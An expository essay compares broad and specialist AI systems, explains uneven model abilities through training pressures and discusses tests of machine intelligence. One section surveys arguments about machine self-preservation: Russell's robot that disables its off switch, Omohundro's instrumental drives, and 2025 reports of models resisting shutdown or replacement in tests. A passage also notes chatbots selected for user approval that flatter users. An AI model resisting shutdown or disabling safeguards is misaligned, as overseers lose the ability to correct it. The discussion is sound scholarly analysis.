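Even if abilities rise together, a developer has to decide whether to build one broad system or several narrow ones. Goldfeder and colleagues argue for specialists, again because resources are limited and whatever a system uses for one task is unavailable for another. They doubt that a system built to fold both proteins and laundry would fold proteins as well as a specialist.

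Their second argument is that tasks can interfere with each other, since two tasks may require opposite adjustments to the same parameter. Researchers call the resulting loss of performance negative transfer. But tasks with shared structure can also help each other, because data from one can make up for a shortage of data for another.

Suppose a shop's forecasting program must choose how much weight to give recent sales of bread and of umbrellas. It estimates the best weight for each product from past data, with some random error. Two specialist programs would each use their own estimate. A shared program would use the average of the two estimates for both products, which halves the variance of the random error but biases the forecasts if the products' best weights differ.

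| Difference between the true best numbers | Variance of each estimate | Expected squared error, separate programs | Expected squared error, shared program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The shared program does better in the first case, where the products are similar and the data are poor. It does worse in the second case because the products differ more, and in the third because good data leave little random error for sharing to reduce. Specialisation should therefore help most when a task is unlike others and data are plentiful. Chess fits, since a chess program can play as many practice games against itself as its developers' computing budget allows. Specialisation should help less with a rare disease, because doctors have seen few cases and knowledge from the rest of medicine is valuable.

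Real networks have billions of parameters and can share some of them across tasks while keeping others separate. Many are divided into sets of parameters called experts, with a small component that chooses which experts to use for each piece of the input. Goldfeder and colleagues consider this routing an admission that uniform generality doesn't work. It does suggest that some specialisation inside a model is useful, but it also weakens the case against broad systems, because a user can still bring every kind of request to the same model. Goldfeder and colleagues allow for this when they say that a system that folds both proteins and laundry will probably lose to a protein specialist unless it recovers specialisation internally.

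Planning, or finding a sequence of actions that leads to a goal, can take an impossibly long time in the worst case, even when the rules are simple. A specialised system can avoid many of the worst cases by assuming that it will only meet certain situations and goals, as when a delivery planner assumes that roads don't move. The worst-case difficulty is a good reason not to expect any system to plan well in every conceivable world, but a broad system can make the same assumption about roads once it identifies the task as planning a delivery.

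Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that competition, in nature and in markets, tends to replace designs that are merely adequate everywhere with ones well matched to their surroundings, so customers will abandon AI systems that are too expensive or inaccurate for the job. Yet they complain that one kind of broad model, the LLM, dominates the field. They blame shared tools and benchmarks, which favor established designs, and this may be part of the reason. But customers may also prefer one system that does many things fairly well to finding, buying and learning to use fifty that each do one thing better.

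Their main empirical example is AlphaFold, whose large gains in accuracy came from a design and training specific to proteins. AlphaFold shows how much a specialist system can do, but it is weaker evidence that specialists beat generalists, because most of the methods it surpassed were specialised too. In a direct test, two teams would get the same data and computing power, and one would build a system for proteins alone while the other built a system that also does a hundred other things.

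### The bitter lesson

The computer scientist Rich Sutton argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that AI methods that take advantage of growing computing power eventually beat those that rely on human knowledge of a subject. Researchers had repeatedly tried to build their own understanding into programs for chess, Go and speech recognition. This helped at first, but the programs that won in the end relied on large amounts of search and learning, which made much of the researchers' work unnecessary.

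Goldfeder and colleagues accept Sutton's lesson that hand-built knowledge stops being useful as computers improve, but they don't think it favors general systems. Many people think it does, because the advantage of a specialist may disappear too. Goldfeder and colleagues distinguish knowing a lot about a subject from concentrating on it. They expect developers to need less and less knowledge of proteins to build a good protein predictor, but they think the predictor will still benefit from working only on proteins.

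How a system should get its abilities is a separate question from how many it should have, and Sutton's lesson addresses only the first. AlphaZero taught itself, in line with that lesson, yet each trained copy played only one game. The lesson does give a reason to expect specialized systems to be surpassed quickly if their advantage comes from their designers' expertise.

Mathematics competitions give a rough idea of how quickly the lead can change between specialised and general systems. In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems made for mathematics, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated the problems into a formal language. In 2025 language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems, working in ordinary language. The comparison is imperfect because the problems were different,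 the later models had a year of general progress behind them, and Google DeepMind had given its model extra training in mathematical reasoning. Google DeepMind's 2025 entry was therefore a broad model with some specialisation, so its result does not fully support either side of the debate.

Similarly, in medicine, Microsoft researchers reported in 2023 that GPT-4, a general model, could beat Med-PaLM 2, which Google had adapted for medicine, on sets of medical questions if they prompted it carefully. This shows that a company can't count on medical training alone to keep it ahead of the best general model. It doesn't show that breadth itself helped, because the two models also differed in their underlying training.

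These comparisons address a different question from the one Goldfeder and colleagues ask. They are probably right that, for a fixed budget and plenty of data, a system devoted to one task will usually do that task better. But budgets aren't fixed, because a developer can spread the cost of a broad model over millions of users with different needs, while it has to recover the cost of a specialist model from a single field. A broad model with a hundred times the computing power may beat a specialist that would have won with equal resources.

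### Many services or one system

In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed that very advanced AI could take the form of "comprehensive AI services". Each service would do a limited job, such as translating a document, designing a part or checking a proof. Together they could do any job people want done, without a single machine that has all the skills and pursues its own long-term goals.

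The list of services could grow, because developing new services would itself be a service. If someone needed a program to identify a new crop disease, some services would collect images, others would train and test a model, and the finished program would join the list. Drexler therefore attributed general ability to the whole process of research and development. No individual service needs to be general, just as no employee of a large company knows how to do everything the company does.

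Many jobs are hard to divide among specialised services. Suppose a town wants a new clinic and uses separate services for the design, the budget and the legal requirements. Moving a staircase might make the building cheaper but break a fire regulation, and fixing that might leave no room for a lift. The services have to share enough information to detect such conflicts, and something has to decide which requirement should give way. Drexler could answer that another service can do this, but that service would need considerable knowledge of buildings, money and law, so it would have some of the breadth of a general system.

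Goldfeder and colleagues also favour combining specialists for important work such as medicine and scientific discovery, and say that engineers should design the coordination rather than assume it will happen. Combining specialists is most practical when people know in advance what kinds of request will arrive. A hospital can use simple rules to send every chest X-ray to one program and every blood test to another. Sorting is harder when a patient arrives with tiredness, a rash and a recent change of job, because the first task is to work out which specialists might be relevant.

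An LLM that can call specialist tools combines the two approaches. For example, when asked for the best move in a chess position, it can send the position to a chess engine and report the answer. The whole system then plays superb chess, even if the language model plays badly without help. A tester who evaluates the whole system, as Burnell and colleagues recommend, would count this chess ability, but a tester who wants to know what the model itself has learned would not.

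Krakauer thinks that testing models without tools will make less and less sense, just as it makes little sense to test people without writing or mathematics. On this view, intelligence belongs to a person or model together with its tools, and a general factor for the unaided model loses much of its meaning. That seems right for predicting what a system can accomplish, but the unaided model's ability still matters when the tools are missing or wrong. For example, if a model that knows nothing about chess copies a position into a chess engine incorrectly, it can't tell that the engine's move, however good, is for the wrong position.

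Calling a tool also takes abilities the tool lacks. The model must recognise that the question is about chess, describe the position accurately and understand the reply. If the user then asks why a beginner would probably miss the move, the engine's calculations are not enough, because the answer also depends on how beginners think. Adding more specialists won't help with a request that none of them covers, unless some part of the system can work out how to combine them or build a new one.

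## How an intelligence not shaped by survival differs in its abilities

Clark's nutcracker, a North American bird, buries thousands of seeds each year and digs them up months later. The scrub jay, a related bird, relies much less on buried seeds and does worse on tests of memory for places. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) use the two birds to illustrate a common method in cognitive science, which is to identify the problems a system developed to solve and predict from them what it will be good and bad at. Birds and people developed to solve problems of survival, but developers choose the problems machines are made to solve, so this method predicts that machines will have different strengths and weaknesses.

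### How a pressure produces a profile

Natural selection improves an ability in small steps. Animals of one species differ slightly, and their offspring inherit some of the differences. If animals with a better memory for places find more food and leave more offspring, they will make up a larger share of the next generation. In the simplest model, the ratio of animals with an advantage to those without it grows by the same factor every generation:

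$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,(1+s)^t$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of animals that have the advantage after $t$ generations, and $s$ is the proportion of extra offspring it brings. With 1% more offspring, the share takes about 920 generations to rise from 1% to 99%. At 25 years per human generation, that is 23,000 years, which is far longer than algebra has existed but short compared with how long walking has.

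Abilities also require resources. A nutcracker with twice the memory would need more brain tissue and therefore more food, and if it already finds nearly all its seeds, the extra memory isn't worth the extra food. An ability that never affected survival or reproduction can improve only as a by-product of one that did.

The first and longest phase of an LLM's training applies a different pressure, which is to predict text. The model receives the start of a passage and gives a probability to every possible next word. If it gave the actual next word a probability of $q$, the training program records an error of $-\log_2 q$ bits and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce it. Suppose a skill raises $q$ from 0.5 to 0.9 wherever it applies, which reduces the error by about 0.85 bits each time. Over a million words, that reduces the total error by about 850 bits if the skill applies once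 in every thousand words, but by less than one bit if it applies only once. Training therefore pushes the model much harder towards common skills than rare ones, even when the rare ones are just as simple and would be just as useful to somebody.

*Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) turns this idea into a general theory. Computing power, data and training time are finite, so most updates go to the changes that reduce error most efficiently, and few go to skills that the data rarely require. In this theory, a rare skill can still develop if it shares most of its parts with a common one.

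Developers then train many models by reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. As The Indian Express describes it, a model works through thousands of mathematics problems and learns which methods lead to the right answer. This works only if the model sometimes succeeds. A model that solves a type of problem 1% of the time has about a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, so most batches of 16 give it no correct solution to learn from. The training also requires an easy and reliable check, which exists for proofs, computer programs and games but not for comforting a friend. Mathematics has benefited greatly, and Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) mentions a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI that solved a famous open research problem in May 2026.

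Companies' choices also shape AI systems. A company that keeps whichever version of a chatbot its users like best may end up with one that flatters them. Researchers also study some abilities much more than others, and *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) suggests that this imbalance may affect what developers work on next.

### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. The contrast is extreme in arithmetic. In 1873, after years of calculating by hand, William Shanks published pi to 707 decimal places, but his result was correct only to the 527th. A computer calculated more than a billion digits in 1989, when no robot could find its way around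 a cluttered room as well as a toddler.

Moravec's explanation was that the parts of the brain that handle sensing and movement evolved over about a billion years, while abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. We have highly developed machinery that handles walking without our noticing, but none for long division, so long division feels harder even though it takes very little computation.

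He thought movement had driven the growth of animal intelligence. His essay *Robots That Rove* (1985) notes that the smartest insects have about a million brain cells and slugs about a thousand, while animals that stay in one place have about a hundred. He believed robot builders already felt the same pressures in their laboratories.

A sceptic can reply that the examples are hand-picked. Plenty of tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as telling whether a room is light or dark, and plenty are hard for both, such as forecasting the weather on a particular day next year. Nobody mentions these tasks because they don't seem paradoxical. To show that difficulty for people and difficulty for machines are inversely related, researchers would have to draw up a list of tasks without knowing the results in advance. This is a good objection to treating the paradox as a law, but it doesn't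 affect the more modest lesson that a task's difficulty for people is a poor guide to how much computation it requires.

Another explanation is that machines lack data on physical skills. The Indian Express points out that the internet records what people do in the digital world but comparatively little about the physical one. Many books cover chess openings, but hardly anyone has written down how hard to squeeze an egg. This explanation overlaps with Moravec's, because people rarely describe skills that evolution has made automatic. But if a skill's difficulty depends on its evolutionary age, machines should acquire the oldest skills last. If it depends on data, even an old skill should become easy once somebody finds a practical way to produce examples of it.

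Recent robots suggest that how hard a skill is for machines depends more on the available training data than on how long ago the skill evolved. Walking is far older than housework, but robots became good at walking first, largely because developers can simulate a pair of legs and let a program practise for the equivalent of many years. In April 2025 the humanoid robot Tiangong Ultra finished a half-marathon in Beijing in about two hours and 40 minutes, with human operators accompanying it and changing its batteries. Cloth, clutter and unfamiliar cupboards are much harder to simulate. The robotics company Physical Intelligence reported in 2025 that its model π0.5 could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never seen, but it still made frequent mistakes.

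LLMs became good at conversation once developers had enough text and computing power. Nearly every child masters this skill, but it was beyond the computers of 1988. LLMs can still make mistakes about things people rarely write down. The Indian Express reports that Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer, told several leading chatbots that he had to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive. They told him to walk, probably because advice about such short distances nearly always recommends walking, while hardly anyone needs to write that a car must be at the garage to be repaired.

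### What genes build in

Animals are born with some abilities already in place. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy* (2025), Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving cars, gives the example of a zebra, which runs within minutes of birth, too soon to have learned how by trial and error.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador used cases like this in his 2019 paper "A Critique of Pure Learning" to argue that most animal behaviour comes from brain wiring largely in place at birth, rather than from clever learning methods. In his view, this wiring also lets animals learn certain things very quickly.

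Genes can't contain a complete wiring diagram of the brain. The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each letter is one of four kinds and so holds two bits, for a total of about 6 billion bits. A brain has roughly 100 billion neurons. If each makes 1,000 connections, a full list needs $10^{14}$ entries, and each entry takes about 37 bits to name the target neuron. The list would need roughly 600,000 times as many bits as the genome holds. Genes must therefore contain rules for growing a brain, such as "cells of this type connect to nearby cells of that type". Zador called this limit the "genomic bottleneck" and suggested that it is helpful, because rules short enough to fit in the genome are likely to work in many situations.

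This is compatible with Chollet's view that evolution supplied little of the knowledge people need, because even a small amount of well-chosen structure can save a great deal of learning. An LLM usually starts with random parameters, so its training has to produce that structure too. Karpathy is reluctant to model AI on the brain for a related reason. In a part of the interview that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, he says brains came from a very different process and "we're not actually running that process".

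### Ciphers and the next word

In 2023, McCoy and colleagues predicted where LLMs would fail by considering what they are trained to do, which is predict the next word in internet text. Because this is a statistical problem, they reasoned that probability would affect LLMs' performance even on tasks where it should be irrelevant. They predicted that models would do worse on rare tasks than on equally difficult common ones, and worse when the correct answer was an unlikely piece of text. They expected unlikely questions to lower performance too, but by less.

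McCoy and colleagues' main example was the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "cat" becomes "dbu". There are 25 possible shifts, and anyone who understands the rule can decode them all. But three are much more common in text than the others: 1, the obvious first example; 3, which Julius Caesar used; and 13, which people use in online forums to hide spoilers. McCoy and colleagues encoded 100 ordinary sentences with every shift, told the models which shift was used, and gave them an example.

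GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences correctly with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It scored at least 50% on each of the three common shifts and below 3% on all the others. This pattern would be very strange in a person, but we would expect it from a system that had seen many examples of some shifts and very few of the rest.

The answer's probability mattered too. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 was right 51% of the time when the hidden message was an ordinary sentence, but 13% of the time when it was an unlikely string of words. Bayes' rule shows why. If $x$ is the coded message and $y$ a possible answer, then

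$$P(y \mid x) \propto P(x \mid y)\,P(y)$$

A model that knew the cipher perfectly would set $P(x \mid y)$ to zero for every wrong answer, so it wouldn't matter how common the right one was. With imperfect knowledge, several answers have a nonzero $P(x \mid y)$, and $P(y)$ then favours the most common. GPT-4, for example, decoded the invented name "Annathon" as "Annabeth". Suppose the coded letters favoured "Annathon" by 9 to 1, but "Annabeth" was 20 times as common in text. The model would then pick "Annabeth", because the combined odds would favour it by 20 to 9.

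Other tasks showed the same pattern. GPT-4 could form a word from the first letters of a list of words 76% of the time, but from their second letters only 3% of the time. It sorted words in alphabetical order with 80% accuracy and in reverse alphabetical order with 32%. Sorting numbers served as a control, because ascending and descending order are about equally common in text. GPT-4 scored 82% and 80% on these, which suggests that it had no general problem with reversing an order.

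McCoy and colleagues claimed that some tasks are harder than others for LLMs, not that LLMs can't do them. They mostly asked the models for answers without step-by-step reasoning, and they analysed only next-word prediction, leaving out the training that comes after it.

Models that reason before answering soon did much better. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested an early version of OpenAI's o1. On the original tasks, the difference between common and rare versions almost disappeared. o1 formed words from first letters with 100% accuracy and from second letters with 99.9%. Some of the difference returned on harder tasks. For example, when every word in a list began with "i", o1 was noticeably better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse. The likelihood of the answer still had a large effect. On ciphers, o1's accuracy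 ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely, and it usually needed more reasoning to reach unlikely answers.

Later results suggest that models mostly no longer struggle with rare shifts. In *Strategy-Induct*, Chen, Huang and Chen (2026) encoded seven-letter words using all 25 shifts. GPT-4o averaged 79.5% when simply told to think step by step, and OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 98.4% at its highest reasoning setting. Single words are easier than whole sentences, so these scores aren't directly comparable with GPT-4's. Chen and colleagues also used only letter strings that are common in text, so their test can't show whether unlikely answers are still harder.

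Newer models also tend towards the expected answer, though less strongly, when the facts in front of them contradict what they learned in training. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) tested this with databases altered to contain false information. Models could usually read a single altered cell correctly. On questions that required combining several pieces of information, Qwen3.5-9B scored about 20 percentage points lower than with the true database, and Gemma-4-E2B-it about 32 points lower. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, the best performer on the hardest questions, fell only from 94.6% to 89.2%. These are small models, and the stronger ones had smaller gaps.

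Most of the specific failures reported in the 2023 paper have therefore disappeared, but its method has held up well. It predicted which tasks would be hard before anyone ran the tests. It also explains the improvement, since training on reasoning is a new pressure and should change a model's profile of abilities. The method is less good at predicting how much a given amount of new training will change that profile, which is what someone deciding whether to rely on a model usually wants to know.

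### Animals and ghosts

In *Animals vs Ghosts*, Karpathy (October 2025) contrasted animals, whose intelligence evolved, with LLMs, which are trained. He wrote that researchers who build LLMs are "summoning ghosts", by which he meant imperfect imitations of people, made from the documents people have left behind. Hua, in *The Man Who Summoned Ghosts*, quotes his suggestion that ghosts may be to animals what planes are to birds. Planes fly without flapping their wings, and it would be odd to call this a defect.

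In *The space of minds*, a post from the following month, Karpathy compares the pressures that shape animals and LLMs. Animals have to keep their bodies alive in a dangerous world, compete with rivals and belong to groups, so evolution gave them fear, curiosity and a lot of brainpower for understanding one another. LLMs are shaped by imitating text, earning rewards on set tasks and winning users' approval. He expects this to make their abilities more uneven, because an animal can die if it fails at any of the many kinds of problem it faces, whereas a model can miscount the letters in "strawberry" and still remain in use.

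Natural selection probably does even out basic competence, since an animal that was excellent at finding food but very bad at noticing predators would not survive for long. But it evens out only the abilities that affect survival and reproduction. People are very bad at multiplying large numbers in their heads, for example, because their ancestors didn't need to do it to survive.

The main objection to the contrast is that evolution shaped LLMs indirectly, because nearly everything they learned from was written by creatures that evolved. Human text is full of fear, loyalty, status and revenge, and a model has to represent these well to predict what a character will say or a forum user will write next. Karpathy accepts much of this objection. He calls LLMs our "first contact" with non-animal intelligence, but adds that their dependence on human writing makes the contrast less clear.

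Some evidence suggests that language models inherit human habits. People are more likely to accept a bad argument if they believe its conclusion, and Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found in 2022 that language models make similar mistakes. Models may have picked up the habit from human reasoning in their training text, or any system that fills gaps in its knowledge with expectations may be prone to it, as GPT-4 was with "Annabeth". *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) provides more direct support. A model trained on someone's reactions can also take on the beliefs that would explain them. The behaviours measured include whether a model changes its answer when a user objects.

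What a model inherits this way depends on what people write down. A program could learn to predict a nutcracker's digging from a complete record of where the bird buried its seeds. It might predict every hole without anything like the bird's memory, and it would learn nothing about flying. Similarly, text passes on human opinions, turns of phrase and styles of argument much better than it passes on balance or the feel of a tool. It also passes on more than any one person knows, because the training text includes writing by chemists, lawyers and Finnish translators, and predicting all of it calls for their combined knowledge.

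LLMs should therefore resemble people most in what people put into words, and least in what people do without words or can't do at all. Further training can increase or reduce this resemblance. Training that rewards success on mathematics problems reinforces any method that works, whether or not a person would think of it. Karpathy told Patel that developers could and should make LLMs somewhat more like animals over time.

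### Would such a machine want to survive?

Abilities are separate from motives. A machine could have very human skills and no wish to go on existing, or very strange skills and a strong tendency to protect itself.

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), LeCun and Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our history. Among our primate ancestors, intelligence helped individuals gain status and have offspring. But intelligence is only a means of reaching goals, they wrote, and doesn't supply the goals. Animals got their survival instinct from natural selection, which AI systems never went through, so AI systems had no need to develop one. LeCun and Zador concluded that a sentient AI wouldn't want to take over the world.

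LeCun and Zador concluded from other intelligent animals that the desire to dominate goes with testosterone more than with intelligence. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while males fight over mates. Orangutans mostly live alone, and only the males compete for dominance. These examples show that intelligence needn't bring a love of power, but they can't show that a machine would have no other reason to seek power or avoid being switched off.

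In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), Steve Omohundro gave a reason why an AI not shaped by survival might still try to preserve itself. A system can usually achieve more of its goal if it continues to exist, has more resources and keeps that goal unchanged. He thought that even a robot built only to play chess would resist being turned off, unless its designers took special care, because it can't win games while it is off. Bostrom developed the argument in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012). Like LeCun and Zador, he held that intelligence can serve almost any final goal, but he pointed out that some intermediate steps, including staying in existence, are useful for very different final goals.

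The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates the point with a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Disabling its off switch would raise its chance of success from 90% to 100%. A robot that simply maximises that chance will disable the switch, even though it doesn't fear death or value its own existence.

Designers could penalize the robot for disabling the switch. If fetching the coffee is worth 1, any penalty above 0.1 makes the robot leave the switch alone. LeCun gave Russell a similar answer. He thought engineers would have to be foolish to leave such safeguards out, and that they could correct mistakes as they appeared. His opponents doubt that anyone can foresee everything that needs a safeguard, especially in a system better than its designers at finding ways around them. Neither side thinks the robot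 needs a survival instinct to disable the switch, so they disagree mainly about how hard the engineering is.

Omohundro's argument applies to systems that plan ahead to achieve something in the world, and much less to a chatbot that answers one question and stops. Some goals, such as shutting down at midnight, give a system no reason to survive. If a system's goal concerns only the result, it may have no reason to finish the job itself rather than leave it to a copy.

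LeCun also considered the debate premature. The Next Web's *Why Facebook’s AI guru isn’t scared of killer robots* (2019) quotes him as saying that, until there was a visible path to autonomous systems with real intelligence, "we are arguing about the sex of angels." His objection is much weaker now that companies sell agents that plan and act for hours with little supervision.

In 2025, Palisade Research, Anthropic and others reported that some leading models sometimes acted to prevent their own shutdown or replacement in artificial tests. Models differed widely, and their behaviour often changed with the wording of their instructions. A model might act this way because being shut down would stop it finishing its task, as Omohundro predicted. It might also be imitating the many stories in its training text about machines that resist shutdown, or it might have misread which instruction took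 priority. None of these explanations requires a stable wish to survive, and the tests haven't established that any model has one.

LeCun and Zador were right that a machine that didn't evolve needn't have a survival instinct, but they concluded too quickly that it wouldn't act as if it had one.

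## What counts as intelligence in something unlike a human

A machine whose abilities come from training rather than survival may be intelligent without resembling a person, so we need a way to recognise intelligence that doesn't depend on that resemblance. Philosophers and AI researchers have mainly used three criteria. The first is human-like behaviour, the basis of Turing's test. The second is success at achieving goals in many situations, which Legg and Hutter expressed as a formula. The third is the right kind of internal process, on the view that behaviour alone can mislead us.

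### The seagull test

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), the psychologist Robert French imagines an island whose people have never seen anything fly except seagulls. Two philosophers there try to define flying. They can't define it as moving through the air, because a tossed pebble does that, or as staying aloft, because clouds and balloons do too. Having wings and feathers also fails as a definition, because penguins have both and don't fly.

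The philosophers give up on defining flight and devise a test. One radar screen shows a real seagull, and another shows a machine that its inventor claims can fly. If no experiment lets the philosophers tell the two apart, they will certify that the machine flies.

The test rightly excludes bullets and soap bubbles, but jets, helicopters, bats and hummingbirds would never pass it either. The philosophers say that failing the test "proves nothing" about whether something can fly, because they meant it only as a sufficient condition. French thinks that a machine that passed Turing's test would likewise be intelligent, but that the test detects only intelligence as humans practise it. His story is therefore an argument against requiring human-like behaviour, and leaves open whether such behaviour is enough.

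A pass-or-fail test also can't rank the things that fail it. Most people would say a dog is more intelligent than a spider, but neither could hold a typed conversation.

French expected computers to fail as well. His interrogator polls people in advance on questions that depend on unconscious associations. For example, "Flugly" is a plausible name for a child's teddy bear but not for a glamorous film star. French thought only something that had lived as people do, falling off bicycles and tasting strawberries, could match the average answers. In 2001 Peter Turney claimed that a simple program could find such answers by counting which words occur together on 350 million web pages. A reply, *Why Co-occurrence Information Alone Is Not Sufficient to Answer Subcognitive Questions*, found that the program failed even on simple questions because it ignored context and the relations between words.

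LLMs do take account of context, and one has passed an easier version of the Turing test. Johnson reports that in a 2025 study judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual people. French wrote in *Peeking Behind the Screen* (2000) that only a "physical, social and behavioural carbon copy" of a person could pass, which now looks wrong for ordinary conversation. However, the judges had only five minutes, and French's interrogator would have been much better prepared. Without instructions to play a particular kind of young person, GPT-4.5 scored only 36%. The instructions presumably didn't make it more intelligent, so the judges were partly measuring style.

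### A machine made of stored answers

People are easily fooled by style. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and replying with a stock question. His secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block asked whether a machine could be mindless even if no judge, however careful, could fault its replies.

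Block imagines a list of every conversation that two people could type in an hour. The list is enormous but finite, because English has a finite number of words. A team of programmers keeps only the conversations in which the second speaker always replies sensibly, perhaps by deciding what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, a machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the judge answers, the machine finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on.

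Block describes a machine that can reply sensibly to anything, but he says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun.

The example counts against both criteria that look only at behaviour. It shows that human-like conversation isn't sufficient for intelligence. It also creates a problem for the goal-achievement criterion, because Legg and Hutter's formula treats an agent as a rule that links each history to the next action, so the score is the same whether reasoning or a table produces the action. Block thinks the example extends to robots, since senses with limited resolution can deliver only a finite number of different inputs in a finite time.

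An obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. On the rough estimate that Block discusses, there are $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences of 20 words. If an hour's conversation has 100 sentences, the number of possible conversations is

$$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$$

which is far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that he needs only a logical possibility, because he is attacking a claim about what "intelligence" means.

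The lookup-table objection works against defining intelligence by behaviour, but behaviour can still be good evidence of intelligence. Since no such table could exist, a real system that talks sensibly for an hour about anything must be doing something other than looking up its replies. An LLM with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each holds $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ bits, so it can't have stored more than a tiny fraction of the conversations it is able to have.

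A defender of the behavioural view could amend the definition to require that an intelligent system give sensible answers without resources that grow exponentially with the length of the task. Block points out that this concedes his argument, because it puts a condition on the internal process. He is right, but the concession is small, because the condition excludes giant lookup tables without requiring anything human.

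Block doesn't require intelligence to be humanlike either. Suppose we traded with Martians, read their journals and enjoyed their films, then discovered that their minds worked quite differently from ours. He writes that it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that they were intelligent. He claims only that some processes don't amount to intelligence, however good the behaviour they produce. He admits that he can't say exactly what the table lacks, beyond a "richness" that may involve general methods of learning and problem solving. His argument therefore helps little with mixed cases, such as a model that has memorised some answers and works out others.

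### Chimpanzees, jays and octopuses

Animals have minds unlike ours, and experiments on them show how hard it is to compare minds fairly. Inoue and Matsuzawa, in *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007), studied chimpanzees that had learned to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. Players saw five numerals for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds before white squares covered them, and then had to touch the squares in the order of the hidden numerals. The shortest duration, 210 milliseconds, is too brief for a player to look around the screen.

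Nine university students became less accurate as the time got shorter. Ayumu, a young chimpanzee, did about equally well at all three speeds and outperformed every student. Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees have a better working memory for numerals than adult humans. Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind briefly while using it.

But Ayumu had practised similar tasks for a long time and did ten test sessions, while each student did one. *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (Silberberg and Kearns, 2009) reports that two people, apparently Silberberg and Kearns themselves, matched Ayumu's accuracy of about 79% at the shortest time once they had practised. Other researchers later trained two students, who did substantially better than Ayumu. Unequal practice is also a flaw in *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees*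 (2023), in which Ayumu and another chimpanzee responded faster than people who were new to the task.

Read, Manrique and Walker (2022) review the evidence in *On the working memory of humans and great apes* and estimate that chimpanzees can hold about two items in working memory, compared with about seven for people. That estimate is hard to reconcile with Ayumu's success with five numerals, so either he is exceptional or practice lets him remember them differently. The students' poor first results didn't show that people can't do the task.

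The scrub jay is a better example of impressive animal memory. In 1998 Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson let scrub jays bury peanuts and wax worms in trays of sand. The jays prefer worms to peanuts, but some had learned that worms rot if left for 124 hours. After four hours, these birds searched mainly where they had buried the worms, but after 124 hours they searched mainly where they had buried the peanuts. Clayton and Dickinson had removed the food before the test, so smell couldn't guide the birds. Jays that had always found fresh worms kept searching for worms after either delay.

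The jays evidently kept track of what they had buried, where, and how long ago. A person might do this by reliving the event, and nobody knows whether jays relive anything, so Clayton and Dickinson called the ability "episodic-like" memory. Either way, it helps the bird find food, which is all that matters under the goal criterion.

Octopuses are much more distant relatives, and most of their nerve cells are in their arms. In 1992 Graziano Fiorito and Pietro Scotto trained some octopuses to choose either a red ball or a white one while others watched. When tested alone, the watchers consistently chose the same ball as the animal they had observed, and they had learned faster than the octopuses trained directly. Seeing another octopus attack a ball may merely have drawn the watchers' attention to it, without their copying a choice. That would be a simpler process, but still useful learning.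 Octopuses don't behave much like people or have nervous systems like ours, so if these results show any intelligence, then intelligence can't require either kind of resemblance.

### Failures with another cause

The students who lost to Ayumu illustrate the distinction between performance and competence, which the linguist Noam Chomsky made famous. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard for success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, while a competent student may panic and perform badly.

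Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers apply the distinction between performance and competence to LLMs in only one direction. Researchers suspect that a model can do well on a test without being competent, but seldom that it can be competent and still do badly. Millière and Rathkopf call this second mistake "auxiliary oversight", meaning that researchers overlook some other factor that caused the failure. For example, scientists test whether an animal recognises itself in a mirror by marking its body and watching whether it tries to remove the mark. An animal that recognises itself may still fail because it doesn't care about the mark.

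Extra demands in a test can have the same effect. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested models on pairs such as "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". Models often did worse when asked which sentence was better than when the researchers compared the probabilities the models assigned to each sentence. Answering the question requires an ability to make judgements about grammar, as well as a grasp of grammar itself.

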